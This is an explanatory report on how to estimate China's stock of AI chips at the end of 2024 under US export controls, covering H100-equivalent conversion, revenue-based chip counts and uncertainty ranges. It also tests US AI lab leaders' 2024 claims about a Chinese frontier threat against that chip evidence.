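# China's supply of AI chips in 2024 under US export controls: how to estimate it, and what it implied about a Chinese frontier threat

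## The chips, the export rules and the unit of measurement

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of them anyone may sell to China. By the end of 2024, Chinese companies still had access to many AI chips: Nvidia chips they had bought legally, smuggled Nvidia chips, Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and chips abroad that they rented through cloud providers. Nobody publishes a total, so analysts have to estimate it from company accounts and press reports, with a good deal of guesswork.

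China's total supply of AI chips matters because chips are one of the few physical limits on how capable a company's models can be. In 2024, the heads of leading US AI companies described China as a rival at the frontier (the most capable models of the time and the labs that build them). An estimate of China's chip supply can help check that claim, provided it separates information that was public by December 2024 from information that came out in 2025 and 2026.

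### What an AI chip does

A large language model is a long list of numbers called weights, often tens or hundreds of billions of them. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but they strain different parts of the hardware.

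Three properties of a chip matter here. Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch numbers from its memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Chip-to-chip links determine how fast a chip can exchange results with other chips.

In training, a chip processes thousands of words at once, so it uses each weight many times per fetch from memory, and arithmetic usually limits its speed. In inference, the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip from 2022, can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic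 for that token, roughly two operations per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's peak speed. An H100 serving a single user therefore spends nearly all its time reading from memory. Operators get more output from the chip by serving many users in the same pass, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, still judges in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the usual bottleneck is memory bandwidth in inference and computing speed in training.

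Fast links between chips matter most for training. A large training run is spread over thousands of chips that must combine their results at every step, and slow links leave them idle. A finished model can normally run on a far smaller group of chips. According to the Institute for Progress, bigger and faster networks help with some of this work, called inference, but most of it does not need them.

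The first US rules restricted chips based on their computing speed and interconnect bandwidth, but set no limit on a finished chip's memory bandwidth, which turned out to matter.

### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. The rule created a category of chip that nobody could send to China without a licence, and it set a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. A chip fell into the category if it was fast enough at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a figure given in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100, its leading chip from 2020, and the newer H100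 met both criteria.

Buyers officially had two weeks before the chip category took effect on 21 October, but in practice they had less, because the government had written to Nvidia in late August 2022 telling it to stop shipping both chips to China without a licence. The rule also left a large loophole, because it covered only chips that exceeded both limits. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips but roughly the same computing speed, and could legally sell them there. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls them barely downgraded. The slower links would have affected anyone training a very large model, but they could still use nearly all of the computing speed.

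BIS closed this loophole a year later with a second rule, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It replaced the link test with limits based on "total processing performance" (peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and "performance density" (that figure divided by the area of the die). The density measure stops designers from getting round the performance limit by using several small chips instead of one large one. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. It was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, after a thirty-day delay, but on 23 October BIS told Nvidia to comply immediately.

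BIS defended its short notice periods when a commenter asked for longer delays, saying that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The year between that rule and the next had much the same effect for finished chips. According to a spring 2025 Institute for Progress paper on Nvidia's next China chip, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government stopped its sale.

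That chip was the H20, which Nvidia sold from February 2024. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, well within the new limits, but more memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not restrict. Chinese companies could also still rent chips. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips going to a company headquartered in China, even if it took delivery elsewhere, and BIS restated this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But no control in force in 2024 was written for cases where a foreign cloud provider owned the chips and a Chinese company used them remotely.

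In December 2024 BIS began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate component, with the limit set by bandwidth per square millimetre. The rule hurt Chinese chip designers, who must buy HBM to put beside their own dies. It did not cover HBM already packaged inside a chip, so the H20 stayed legal. Buyers had an unusually long warning because the plan leaked nearly six months before the rule, the Institute for Progress found, and Huawei used the time to stockpile.

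H20 sales ended in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia directly that the chip needed a licence, without publishing a new threshold. The legal basis was an older rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China, which the Institute for Progress had just urged BIS to use. The institute calculated that a Chinese data centre could hold no more than about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer. Buyers had no formal notice, though press reports had suggested that a rule was ready. The date matters for an estimate of the position at the end of 2024 because every H20 that Nvidia shipped to an ordinary Chinese customer that year was sold openly, and nobody in December 2024 could know when the sales would stop.

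Since then the US has loosened its rules on sales and tightened those on rental. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The new policy applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, caps shipments of each product to China at half of its US shipments, and requires testing in the United States. The US government is to receive 25 per cent of the proceeds (Roll Call, 2026). From December 2025 through May 2026 it approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3.4 million requested, according to congressional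 records in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Few had arrived by the summer. The licences carry the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes's *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, with most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The US began controlling rental on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered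 companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which describes the rule, calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", so the status of what Chinese companies rented in 2024 is now in some dispute.

### The H100-equivalent

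The rules left China with a mixture of chips of very different strength, and a plain count of them would mean little. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents, written H100e. The method, which ChinaTalk takes from the research group Epoch AI, is to divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

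An A100 has a peak of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 has 1,979 trillion, so an A100 is worth 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.32 H100e. For each of the other chips, the factor is ChinaTalk's H100e figure for that type divided by its count of those chips. ChinaTalk gives one total for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, so that factor is an average over the chips the company has sold. This calculation uses only the ratios, and the accuracy of the counts is a separate question.

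| Chip | Designer | H100e total ÷ number of chips | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 62,363 ÷ 197,789 | 0.32 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 38,175 ÷ 121,077 | 0.32 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,423 ÷ 116,423 | 1.0 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 223,658 ÷ 1,495,352 | 0.15 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 201,798 ÷ 600,000 | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 498,971 ÷ 650,000 | 0.77 |
| All Cambricon AI chips (average) | Cambricon | 44,030 ÷ 170,000 | 0.26 |

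The Nvidia factors are reliable because they come from published specifications, but Huawei's are less certain. The 910C joins two of the dies used in the 910B, which suggests a factor of about 0.67, but the factor in the table is about 14 per cent higher. The Institute for Progress puts the H200's processing power about 32 per cent above the 910C's. Since the H200 computes at the same speed as an H100, this implies a factor of 0.76, which gives some support to the higher number. However, ChinaTalk names the conversion factors, "especially Huawei's", as a main source of error in its figure for Chinese-made chips.

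The larger problem is that the H100e measures only one of the three properties that matter. On this scale, nearly seven H20s equal one H100, which is about right for training. For inference, however, the Institute for Progress found the H20 to be 20 per cent faster than the H100. The H20 reads memory at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it reads the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100. The H20's arithmetic is much slower, at about half a millisecond per token, but with one user this adds no delay because it happens while the chip is reading from memory.

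On these peak figures, the H20 falls behind the H100 once about 44 users share a pass, because each extra user adds arithmetic without requiring the chip to read the weights again. The true crossover is probably higher, because the chip must also fetch each user's stored conversation from memory, which favours the H20. "As good as an H100 or better" therefore describes the H20 fairly for fast-response service in which few users share a pass, but overstates its performance in bulk processing.

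Counting in H100e distorts the comparison between the H20 and Huawei's best chip, the 910C. One 910C counts for about five H20s in H100e, but the Institute for Progress cites reports that it reaches around 60 per cent of an H100's performance at inference, which would make it half as useful as a single H20 for that work. An estimate of how many users China could serve should therefore add up memory bandwidth, which would change both the total and the ranking of suppliers.

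By late 2024, training and inference were not separate enough for H100e to settle who could build a frontier model. Labs had begun to have models generate their own training data, and to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the good ones. Both methods rely on inference. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had been public since September 2024, so an attentive observer that December had reason to give the H20 more weight than 0.15, but there was no agreed way to decide how much more.

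Other distortions instead make China's stock look stronger than it was. An H800 counts as 1.0 despite its slower links. The unit also treats 8-bit whole numbers and 8-bit floating-point numbers alike, although training mostly needs floating-point numbers, which the A100 cannot process at 8 bits. In a training run that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, an A100 must use 16-bit arithmetic instead and is worth about 0.16 of an H100, half its official score. Every factor is also based on peak speed, so a 910C adds 0.77 to the total even when it is idle because of a fault. The Institute for Progress describes Huawei's chips as less reliable than American ones and their software as prone to malfunction, particularly in large clusters, and notes that Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

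For these reasons, H100e works best as a rough measure of training capacity. A total in H100e should come with a breakdown by chip, because a stock of H800s and a stock of H20s with the same total would be suited to quite different uses.

### Stock, flow and ranges

A stock is the number of chips that someone holds at a date. A flow is the number they acquire over a period. The evidence on China mostly concerns flows: a year's smuggling, a quarter's sales, the dies a factory turned out. To get the stock at the end of 2024 one has to add up the flows from every earlier year and subtract the chips that have failed or gone out of use, which almost nobody can observe. (ChinaTalk says outright that it makes no deduction for burnt-out chips.)

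Mixing the two up produces large errors. Nvidia sold the H20 until April 2025, so a lifetime total for the chip overstates what China had in December 2024. A chip can also be ordered months before it is delivered, and delivered months before anyone switches it on. In an extreme case, licences approved in 2026 covered 879,000 chips, but exports of the H200 were still "minimal" by July. Customers never hold the chips they rent, so rented chips should be measured by the capacity available to the customer at the date in question.

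Company accounts record legal sales, but smuggling and rental have to be estimated from incomplete evidence, and analysts tend to use Monte Carlo simulation for this. The method replaces each unknown number with a range of plausible values, some likelier than others. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute, for example, uses a range of possible sizes for each known overseas data centre, narrow where someone has confirmed the number of chips and wide where nobody has. It also applies a multiplier, itself uncertain, to account for sites that nobody has found. The computer picks one value at random from each range, calculates the total and repeats the process, 200,000 times in ChinaTalk's simulation of smuggling. Half of the resulting totals fall on either side of the median, and the 90 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

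The width of the interval comes from the ranges the analyst entered, so it reflects the analyst's uncertainty and is only as reliable as those judgements. Running the simulation 400,000 times instead of 200,000 does not narrow it the way questioning more people narrows a poll's margin of error. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 was 240,000 H100e. After news broke of a single alleged plot to divert $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, the author raised the lower bound, and the median rose 30 per cent to 312,000.

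The intervals are also lopsided, because these models multiply uncertain quantities together. The 90 per cent interval around that median of 312,000 runs from 176,000 to 565,000. The top is almost twice as far from the median as the bottom is, but each differs from it by a factor of roughly 1.8. Such a result is therefore more naturally read as uncertain by a factor of 1.8 than as plus or minus some number of chips.

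ChinaTalk estimates total smuggling over 2024 and 2025 at 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e by adding the low ends of the two yearly ranges, then the high ends. It calls the result a 90 per cent interval, but the range is too wide for that if the errors in the two years are independent, because the chance that both true figures lie below their low ends is then 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or one in 400. The label would be about right only if the same error affected both years, such as a wrong estimate of how much smuggling goes undetected, which is quite possible. A sounder method is to add the two years within each random draw, including any shared errors, and take the interval from the sums.

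## The claim to be tested: what US lab leaders said about China and chips in 2024

An estimate of China's chip supply can support or weaken a claim only if the claim is stated clearly enough to test. The US lab leaders who called China a rival in 2024 meant different things by it, and none of the statements below included a figure for China's chip supply.

### OpenAI's case for building faster

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Axios (2024) interviewed him the day before and published long extracts. Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'* that Altman described a choice between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian states, and called control of the technology the "urgent question of our time". Altman wrote that "if they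 manage to take the lead on AI", authoritarian governments would force companies to share user data and would build new tools for spying and cyberattack. He told Axios that democracies had "the opportunity" to win, but that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington.

Altman asked for better security against the theft of model weights, far more data centres and power plants, a clearer policy on exports and foreign investment, and some international body to govern AI. On export policy, he wanted "clarity around how the United States intends to implement export controls" and rules on which chips other countries could host in their data centres. He was asking for clear rules, and not obviously for tighter ones. The extracts contain no estimate of how many chips China had.

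OpenAI (2024) went further in its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, dated 13 November. It wrote that the United States was ahead but that China, "fixated on seizing the lead by 2030, is building faster" and was "increasing its production of chips and energy". It placed the loss of the American lead in the future but described the faster building as already happening. Of the statements considered here, the one about chip production comes closest to a factual claim about Chinese chips. It is very hard to check, because OpenAI gave no figure for chips and the statement would be true whether Chinese output was growing from a tiny base or a large one. OpenAI did compare reactors, with 23 under construction in China against "only a handful" in the United States, and it judged energy "above all" to be critical to keeping the lead.

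The blueprint also called for government help in the form of faster permits, a national programme of power lines, and guarantees for large energy projects. A company that wants public backing for data centres has a reason to stress how fast a rival is building. The claim may still be true, but this incentive makes it weak evidence on its own.

Altman told Fox News on 1 December 2024 that AI needs huge amounts of power, chips and data centres, and that "we need to build that here", according to Fortune (2024). He was talking about the chips America needed, although Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman looking forward to working with Trump admin* presented the interview as being about the US lead over China. OpenAI's language hardened slightly in January 2025, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the lead was "not as big as it once was", in Fox Business' *US must win AI race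 as China gains ground*.

### Anthropic's case for withholding chips

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave chips a much more definite role in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about the benefits of what he calls powerful AI, which he compares to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a section on peace and governance, he argues that democracies need to have the upper hand when such systems arrive. His "current guess" at how to achieve this is an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and work on "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment". It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

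In setting out this argument, Amodei names China once, as the country that free trade was supposed to liberalise and did not. He writes that the world seems "headed for a second Cold War", but does not say how close Chinese labs were to the frontier or how many chips they had. The danger is again conditional, this time on who leads when powerful AI arrives. He says that even a temporary advantage might be enough, so the size of the lead at that point matters much more to his argument than whether China eventually catches up.

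Amodei's strategy of blocking China's access to chips is worthwhile only if chips are what limits China, and evidence about chips can test that assumption. He spelled out the assumption in January 2025, when, as 404 Media reported, he argued that the US needed chip controls to keep China from "a commanding lead".

### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, sounded calmer. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download, and Zuckerberg discussed China in an interview with Bloomberg. He said it was unrealistic to think the US would ever be years ahead, but that a lead of a few months could "compound", according to Daily Maverick's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The Express Tribune quotes him as saying that staying five or ten years ahead was not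 a "reasonable goal", but that a perpetual "six-month or eight-month lead" was.

Zuckerberg was relaxed about Chinese competition but thought it was very strong. He expected China to stay within months of the frontier even if American policy went well. He gave no chip figure for China to support this. The only chip count in Bloomberg's report is for Meta, which expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

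Zuckerberg's view also suited Meta's business. Critics worried that Chinese companies would build on Llama, but if China will be only months behind anyway, the United States loses little when Meta gives away the weights. In a guest post for ChinaTalk, Chavez, a former Google policy executive, compared the two men's July texts and found that Altman argued for more control and regulation, and Zuckerberg for open collaboration. Zuckerberg thought that "locking everything down would hamstring us", but he was arguing against closed models, and Bloomberg reported no view of his on chip controls.

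Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made no comparable claim about China in two long interviews that year. In February the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the theft of model weights, and Hassabis answered that "rogue nation-states and other dangerous actors" would have a strong incentive to try. He named no country, and he hoped for an international consensus on AI, ideally at the level of the United Nations. When he spoke to Axios (2024) in October, the published interview did not mention China at all. (By January 2026 he was putting the Chinese lag at months, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026).)

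Altman also raised the possibility of theft in July. A government that steals a finished model can skip the training and needs chips only for inference, which H20s would do well.

In October 2024, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, told an investment summit in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'*). This was his best-known warning of the autumn, and it was about the technology itself. In September, Semafor had compared xAI's new cluster of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) with the data centre Microsoft ran for OpenAI, not with anything in China. In August 2025, Musk named Chinese companies as xAI's toughest rivals, citing China's electricity supply and hardware manufacturing. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI challenge* (2025) called this a surprising shift,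 but the statement came too late to show what he believed in 2024.

### Three meanings of a Chinese frontier threat

These statements support at least three different claims:

- **(a)** A Chinese lab matches or passes the best US model within about two years, so by roughly the end of 2026.
- **(b)** China stays behind only while export controls hold.
- **(c)** China builds its own chip industry and overtakes the United States in the long run.

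In (a), "the best US model" has to mean the best one available on the same day. A lab that is always eight months behind will match the best American model of December 2024 by August 2025, but American labs will have better models by then. The steady lead of six to eight months that Zuckerberg described would therefore make (a) false, though only narrowly. Amodei's strategy is closest to (b). OpenAI's November sentence fits (c) best because it mentions chip production and 2030. Altman's July article is compatible with all three, which is partly why it is difficult to test.

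A piece of evidence supports a claim to the extent that it was more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone gives (a) a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report that is twice as likely to appear if (a) is true as if it is false raises the odds to 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent. A report that confirms what the person already assumed changes the odds very little, so a lab leader who took heavy smuggling for granted in 2024 had little reason to react to one more story about it.

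### Chip evidence for and against each claim

For (a), the important number is how many chips a single Chinese lab could use together for training, compared with a leading US lab. Meta's 350,000 H100s and xAI's 100,000 GPUs are useful comparisons, although Semafor doubted that xAI had the power to run all of its chips at once. A national total can mislead badly here. If China had 700,000 H100e (a made-up figure), twice Meta's count, and ten companies split them equally, each would have a fifth of what Meta had. A company whose share was mostly H20s would also have to link several hundred thousand chips to match the speed of 70,000 H100s.

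Having enough chips for one big training run would not be sufficient either. Hassabis told Patel that inventing new methods takes "quite a lot of compute", because a lab has to try many ideas at a reasonable scale and some ideas work only at a large scale. So the strongest chip evidence for (a) would be a Chinese lab with a large cluster of H100-class chips, spare capacity for experiments, and more chips due in 2025 and 2026. Chips spread thinly across many owners would be evidence against (a), but it could still be true, since a lab with better methods can match a rival that has more chips.

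Claim (b) is about what the controls do, and a chip count can't settle it without knowing how far behind China is:

| | China stays behind | China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Controls keep chips scarce | Fits (b) | Counts against (b) |
| Chips get through in large numbers | Counts against (b) | Fits (b) |

A high estimate of smuggling is thus ambiguous. Someone convinced of (b) should take it as a reason to expect China to catch up, which makes (a) more likely. If China then stays behind, (b) was probably wrong and something else was holding its labs back, perhaps software, power or experience. Large numbers of idle chips in China would suggest the same. Signs of a shortage, such as labs postponing training runs or paying far above list price for smuggled chips, would support the idea that the controls were constraining Chinese labs, but wouldn't show whether China would catch up without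 the controls.

The timing makes (b) even harder to judge from 2024. Chips that Chinese companies bought before a rule took effect, such as their H800s, kept working afterwards. A Chinese lab that did well in 2024 may have been relying on chips bought earlier, so its success is weaker evidence about the controls than it seems.

For (c), the flow of Chinese-made chips and its growth rate matter more than the stock at the end of 2024. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips add nothing to that flow. If anything, paying a smuggler's markup shows that buyers don't yet find domestic chips good enough. Huawei's output is the main evidence, but an Ascend chip counts fully towards (c) only if Chinese factories made the die and the memory and can keep making them. A chip assembled from foreign or stockpiled parts is much weaker evidence.

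Growing output is also not enough, because American supply grows as well. If US supply per year is R times China's, and the two grow by constant yearly factors g(US) and g(China), China draws level after

years = ln R ÷ ln(g(China) ÷ g(US))

In another example with invented numbers, R is 10, China's output doubles each year, and American supply grows by 50% a year. China would then catch up in about eight years. If American supply also doubled each year, China would never catch up, even though its output was growing just as fast. OpenAI's remark that China was increasing its production of chips is consistent with both cases.

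Export controls can also affect (a) and (c) in opposite directions. A ban on Nvidia's chips makes it harder for a Chinese lab to reach the frontier soon, but it also gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment directly hinder Huawei's suppliers. Amodei's strategy included both kinds of control.

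## How to count the Nvidia chips China bought legally

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's chip supply. Nvidia is a listed company, so every quarter it reports its sales and roughly where its customers are. It doesn't publish how many chips of each type went to China, so analysts estimate those numbers from its revenue. ChinaTalk is more confident in this part of its estimate than in any other. That confidence seems justified, although a careless choice of inputs can still double the result.

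### From revenue to a number of chips

The calculation needs three inputs:

chips = Nvidia's compute revenue × the share of it that came from the Chinese version of the chip ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into compute (the processors, and any servers it builds around them) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). Only compute revenue belongs in the formula. Networking brought in $13.0 billion in fiscal 2025, and including it would overstate the number of chips by about 13 per cent.

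Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025. This suits the H20, which went on sale in February 2024. Epoch AI puts compute revenue for that year at $102.3 billion, almost exactly the $102.2 billion in Nvidia's *Segment Information*. It attributes about 13 per cent of this to the H20 and assumes that Nvidia received between $10,000 and $15,000 per chip, with a central value of about $12,200. The rest is arithmetic:

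- $102.3 billion × 0.13 = $13.3 billion of H20 sales
- $13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 = about 1.09 million chips
- 1.09 million × 0.15 = about 160,000 H100e

Changing the share by three percentage points either way, and the price across Epoch AI's whole range, gives these numbers of H20s:

| H20 share of compute revenue | $10,000 per chip | $12,200 per chip | $15,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 million | 0.84 million | 0.68 million |
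| 13% | 1.33 million | 1.09 million | 0.89 million |
| 16% | 1.64 million | 1.34 million | 1.09 million |

The lowest and highest corners of the table correspond to about 100,000 and 245,000 H100e. Both are unlikely, because each requires the share and the price to be wrong in ways that push the estimate in the same direction. With a share of 13 per cent, the chip count ranges from 0.89 to 1.33 million depending on the price.

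Nvidia published no H20 revenue for 2024, so Epoch AI estimated the H20's share of its compute revenue from two facts. China provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. In the quarter to April 2025, when Nvidia (2025) did disclose H20 sales, they came to $4.6 billion, or about 13 per cent of compute revenue. The two percentages happen to agree, but they measure different things, because the first covers everything Nvidia sells in China, including gaming cards and network switches.

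Nvidia's total sales to China can be used to check the two H20 figures against each other. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia billed $17.1 billion to customers in China, according to Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts of company data. If $13.3 billion of that was for H20s, $3.8 billion was for everything else. In the April 2025 quarter, Nvidia billed $5.5 billion to China, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025). Subtracting $4.6 billion for H20s leaves $0.9 billion, or $3.6 billion at a yearly rate. The two remainders are close enough to make 13 per cent believable for the year as a whole. They provide much less support for the estimated timing of H20 sales within the year. Epoch AI applies roughly the same share throughout, so its figure for the first weeks after the launch could easily be too high.

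### Prices: chips, servers and middlemen

The price that belongs in the formula is Nvidia's average compute revenue per chip. Press reports usually give something else.

Many reported prices are for whole servers, which normally hold eight chips along with ordinary processors, memory, networking and a case. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the eight chips in an H100 server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per chip. Dividing revenue by the server price per chip when Nvidia mostly sold the chips alone would give a count about 30 per cent too low. The error is larger for the A100. Nvidia's A100 server listed at $199,000, or $25,000 per chip, when a chip on its own cost about $10,000.

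Nvidia sells some complete servers, so the price of a bare chip is slightly too low for the formula. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that these servers made up about 20 per cent of data-centre revenue, which would mean that parts other than AI chips made up less than 10 per cent of that revenue. It accounts for this by raising the upper end of its price ranges rather than making a separate correction.

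For the H20, Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the hardware site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. Epoch AI's central price estimate is near the bottom of this range. That is defensible because large internet companies probably got discounts, and distributors' prices include a margin that Nvidia doesn't receive. But if the average price was $13,500, the middle of the Reuters range, fiscal 2025 sales were about 985,000 chips, not 1.09 million.

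Reported prices for the H800 vary widely. Reuters found eight-chip H800 servers selling for 2 million yuan (about $280,000, or $35,000 per chip), while another article gave street prices of up to $69,000 per chip. Epoch AI discards the top of that range as unrepresentative and uses $25,000 to $35,000. Using $69,000 instead would cut the estimated number of H800s by more than half.

The method has had one good test outside China. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, excluding China. Epoch AI's revenue model had produced estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 per cent too high and 15 per cent too low respectively. Errors for China could be larger, because nobody outside Nvidia has a unit count to compare with and the estimator has to guess China's share as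 well as the price.

### Where the customer is

Location causes bigger errors than price. In its report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it sent the bill, even if the chips were for an indirect customer somewhere else. For example, it billed $23.7 billion to Singapore that year, 18 per cent of its revenue, but said that shipments there came to less than 2 per cent. Customers used Singapore mainly to centralise their invoicing.

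In the autumn of 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. It sold $25.0 billion to customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2025, compared with $17.1 billion by billing address. The $7.9 billion gap presumably includes purchases by Chinese companies that paid through foreign subsidiaries. Some of it could also be for goods that never entered China, such as chips that a Chinese or Hong Kong server maker bought, assembled into servers and sold entirely abroad. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may both differ from the headquarters location.

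Dividing the $25.0 billion by the price of an H20 gives about 2.05 million chips, nearly twice the estimate above. That is too high because much of the money was for other products, and some of the chips may be in other countries. The billing figure can be too low because it leaves out H20s that a Chinese company paid for through Singapore. Nvidia's direct statement of H20 revenue for one quarter of 2025 is so useful for estimating 2024 because it avoids both problems, since it depends on the product and not the address.

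Product revenue also includes a small amount from sales outside China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China in its final quarter of H20 sales. At 2025 prices, that is roughly 44,000 chips, or 3 per cent of all H20s.

### The counts for each chip

Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counts about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk's original figures are given to the last chip, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that it leaves figures unrounded only because they add up slightly more accurately that way. The upper end of most of its 90 per cent intervals is about twice the lower end.

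The H20 total runs into 2025, but the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* make it possible to cut it off at the end of 2024:

| Quarter | H20s | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 139,117 | 20,807 |
| April–June 2024 | 223,789 | 33,472 |
| July–September 2024 | 274,454 | 41,050 |
| October–December 2024 | 325,386 | 48,668 |
| **2024 total** | **962,746** | **143,997** |
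| 2025 | 532,606 | 79,661 |

About a third of the H20s therefore arrived after the date that matters here. The 963,000 for calendar 2024 is consistent with the 1.09 million for fiscal 2025, which includes most of January 2025. At the late-2024 rate of about 108,000 chips a month, subtracting those weeks lowers the fiscal-year figure to roughly a million.

The series omits very few H20s at its end. After the April 2025 ban, Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the licences it received that August, which would be some 5,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts total H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100e. This isn't independent confirmation, because $13.3 billion for fiscal 2025 plus $4.6 billion for the following quarter is $17.9 billion.

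Epoch AI had less evidence for the A800 and H800. Nvidia has never published revenue for either chip, so Epoch AI inferred it from what Chinese customers spent on data-centre products, about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total at the time. Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2024 was $38.9 billion, and 19 per cent of that is $7.4 billion, but Epoch AI's counts imply only about $4.9 billion for the two chips together. The figures differ because worldwide sales were growing very fast, and the last and largest quarter came after the October 2023 rules had stopped sales to China.

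The split of spending between the A800 and the H800 is partly a guess, but it has little effect on the estimate of total computing power. At Epoch AI's central prices, a billion dollars buys about 82,000 A800s (26,000 H100e) or 34,000 H800s (34,000 H100e). An error in the split could therefore make the chip count badly wrong but leave the H100e total nearly right.

### The missing years of the A100

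The A100 count is the weakest of the four. Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so we can't estimate sales to China from the revenue of a China-only model. ChinaTalk presents its figure of 198,000 as purchases between the chip's release in 2020 and the export controls of October 2022, and says that its numbers reflect Epoch AI's data. But Epoch AI's data on Nvidia begin in 2022, so they don't cover purchases in 2020 or 2021.

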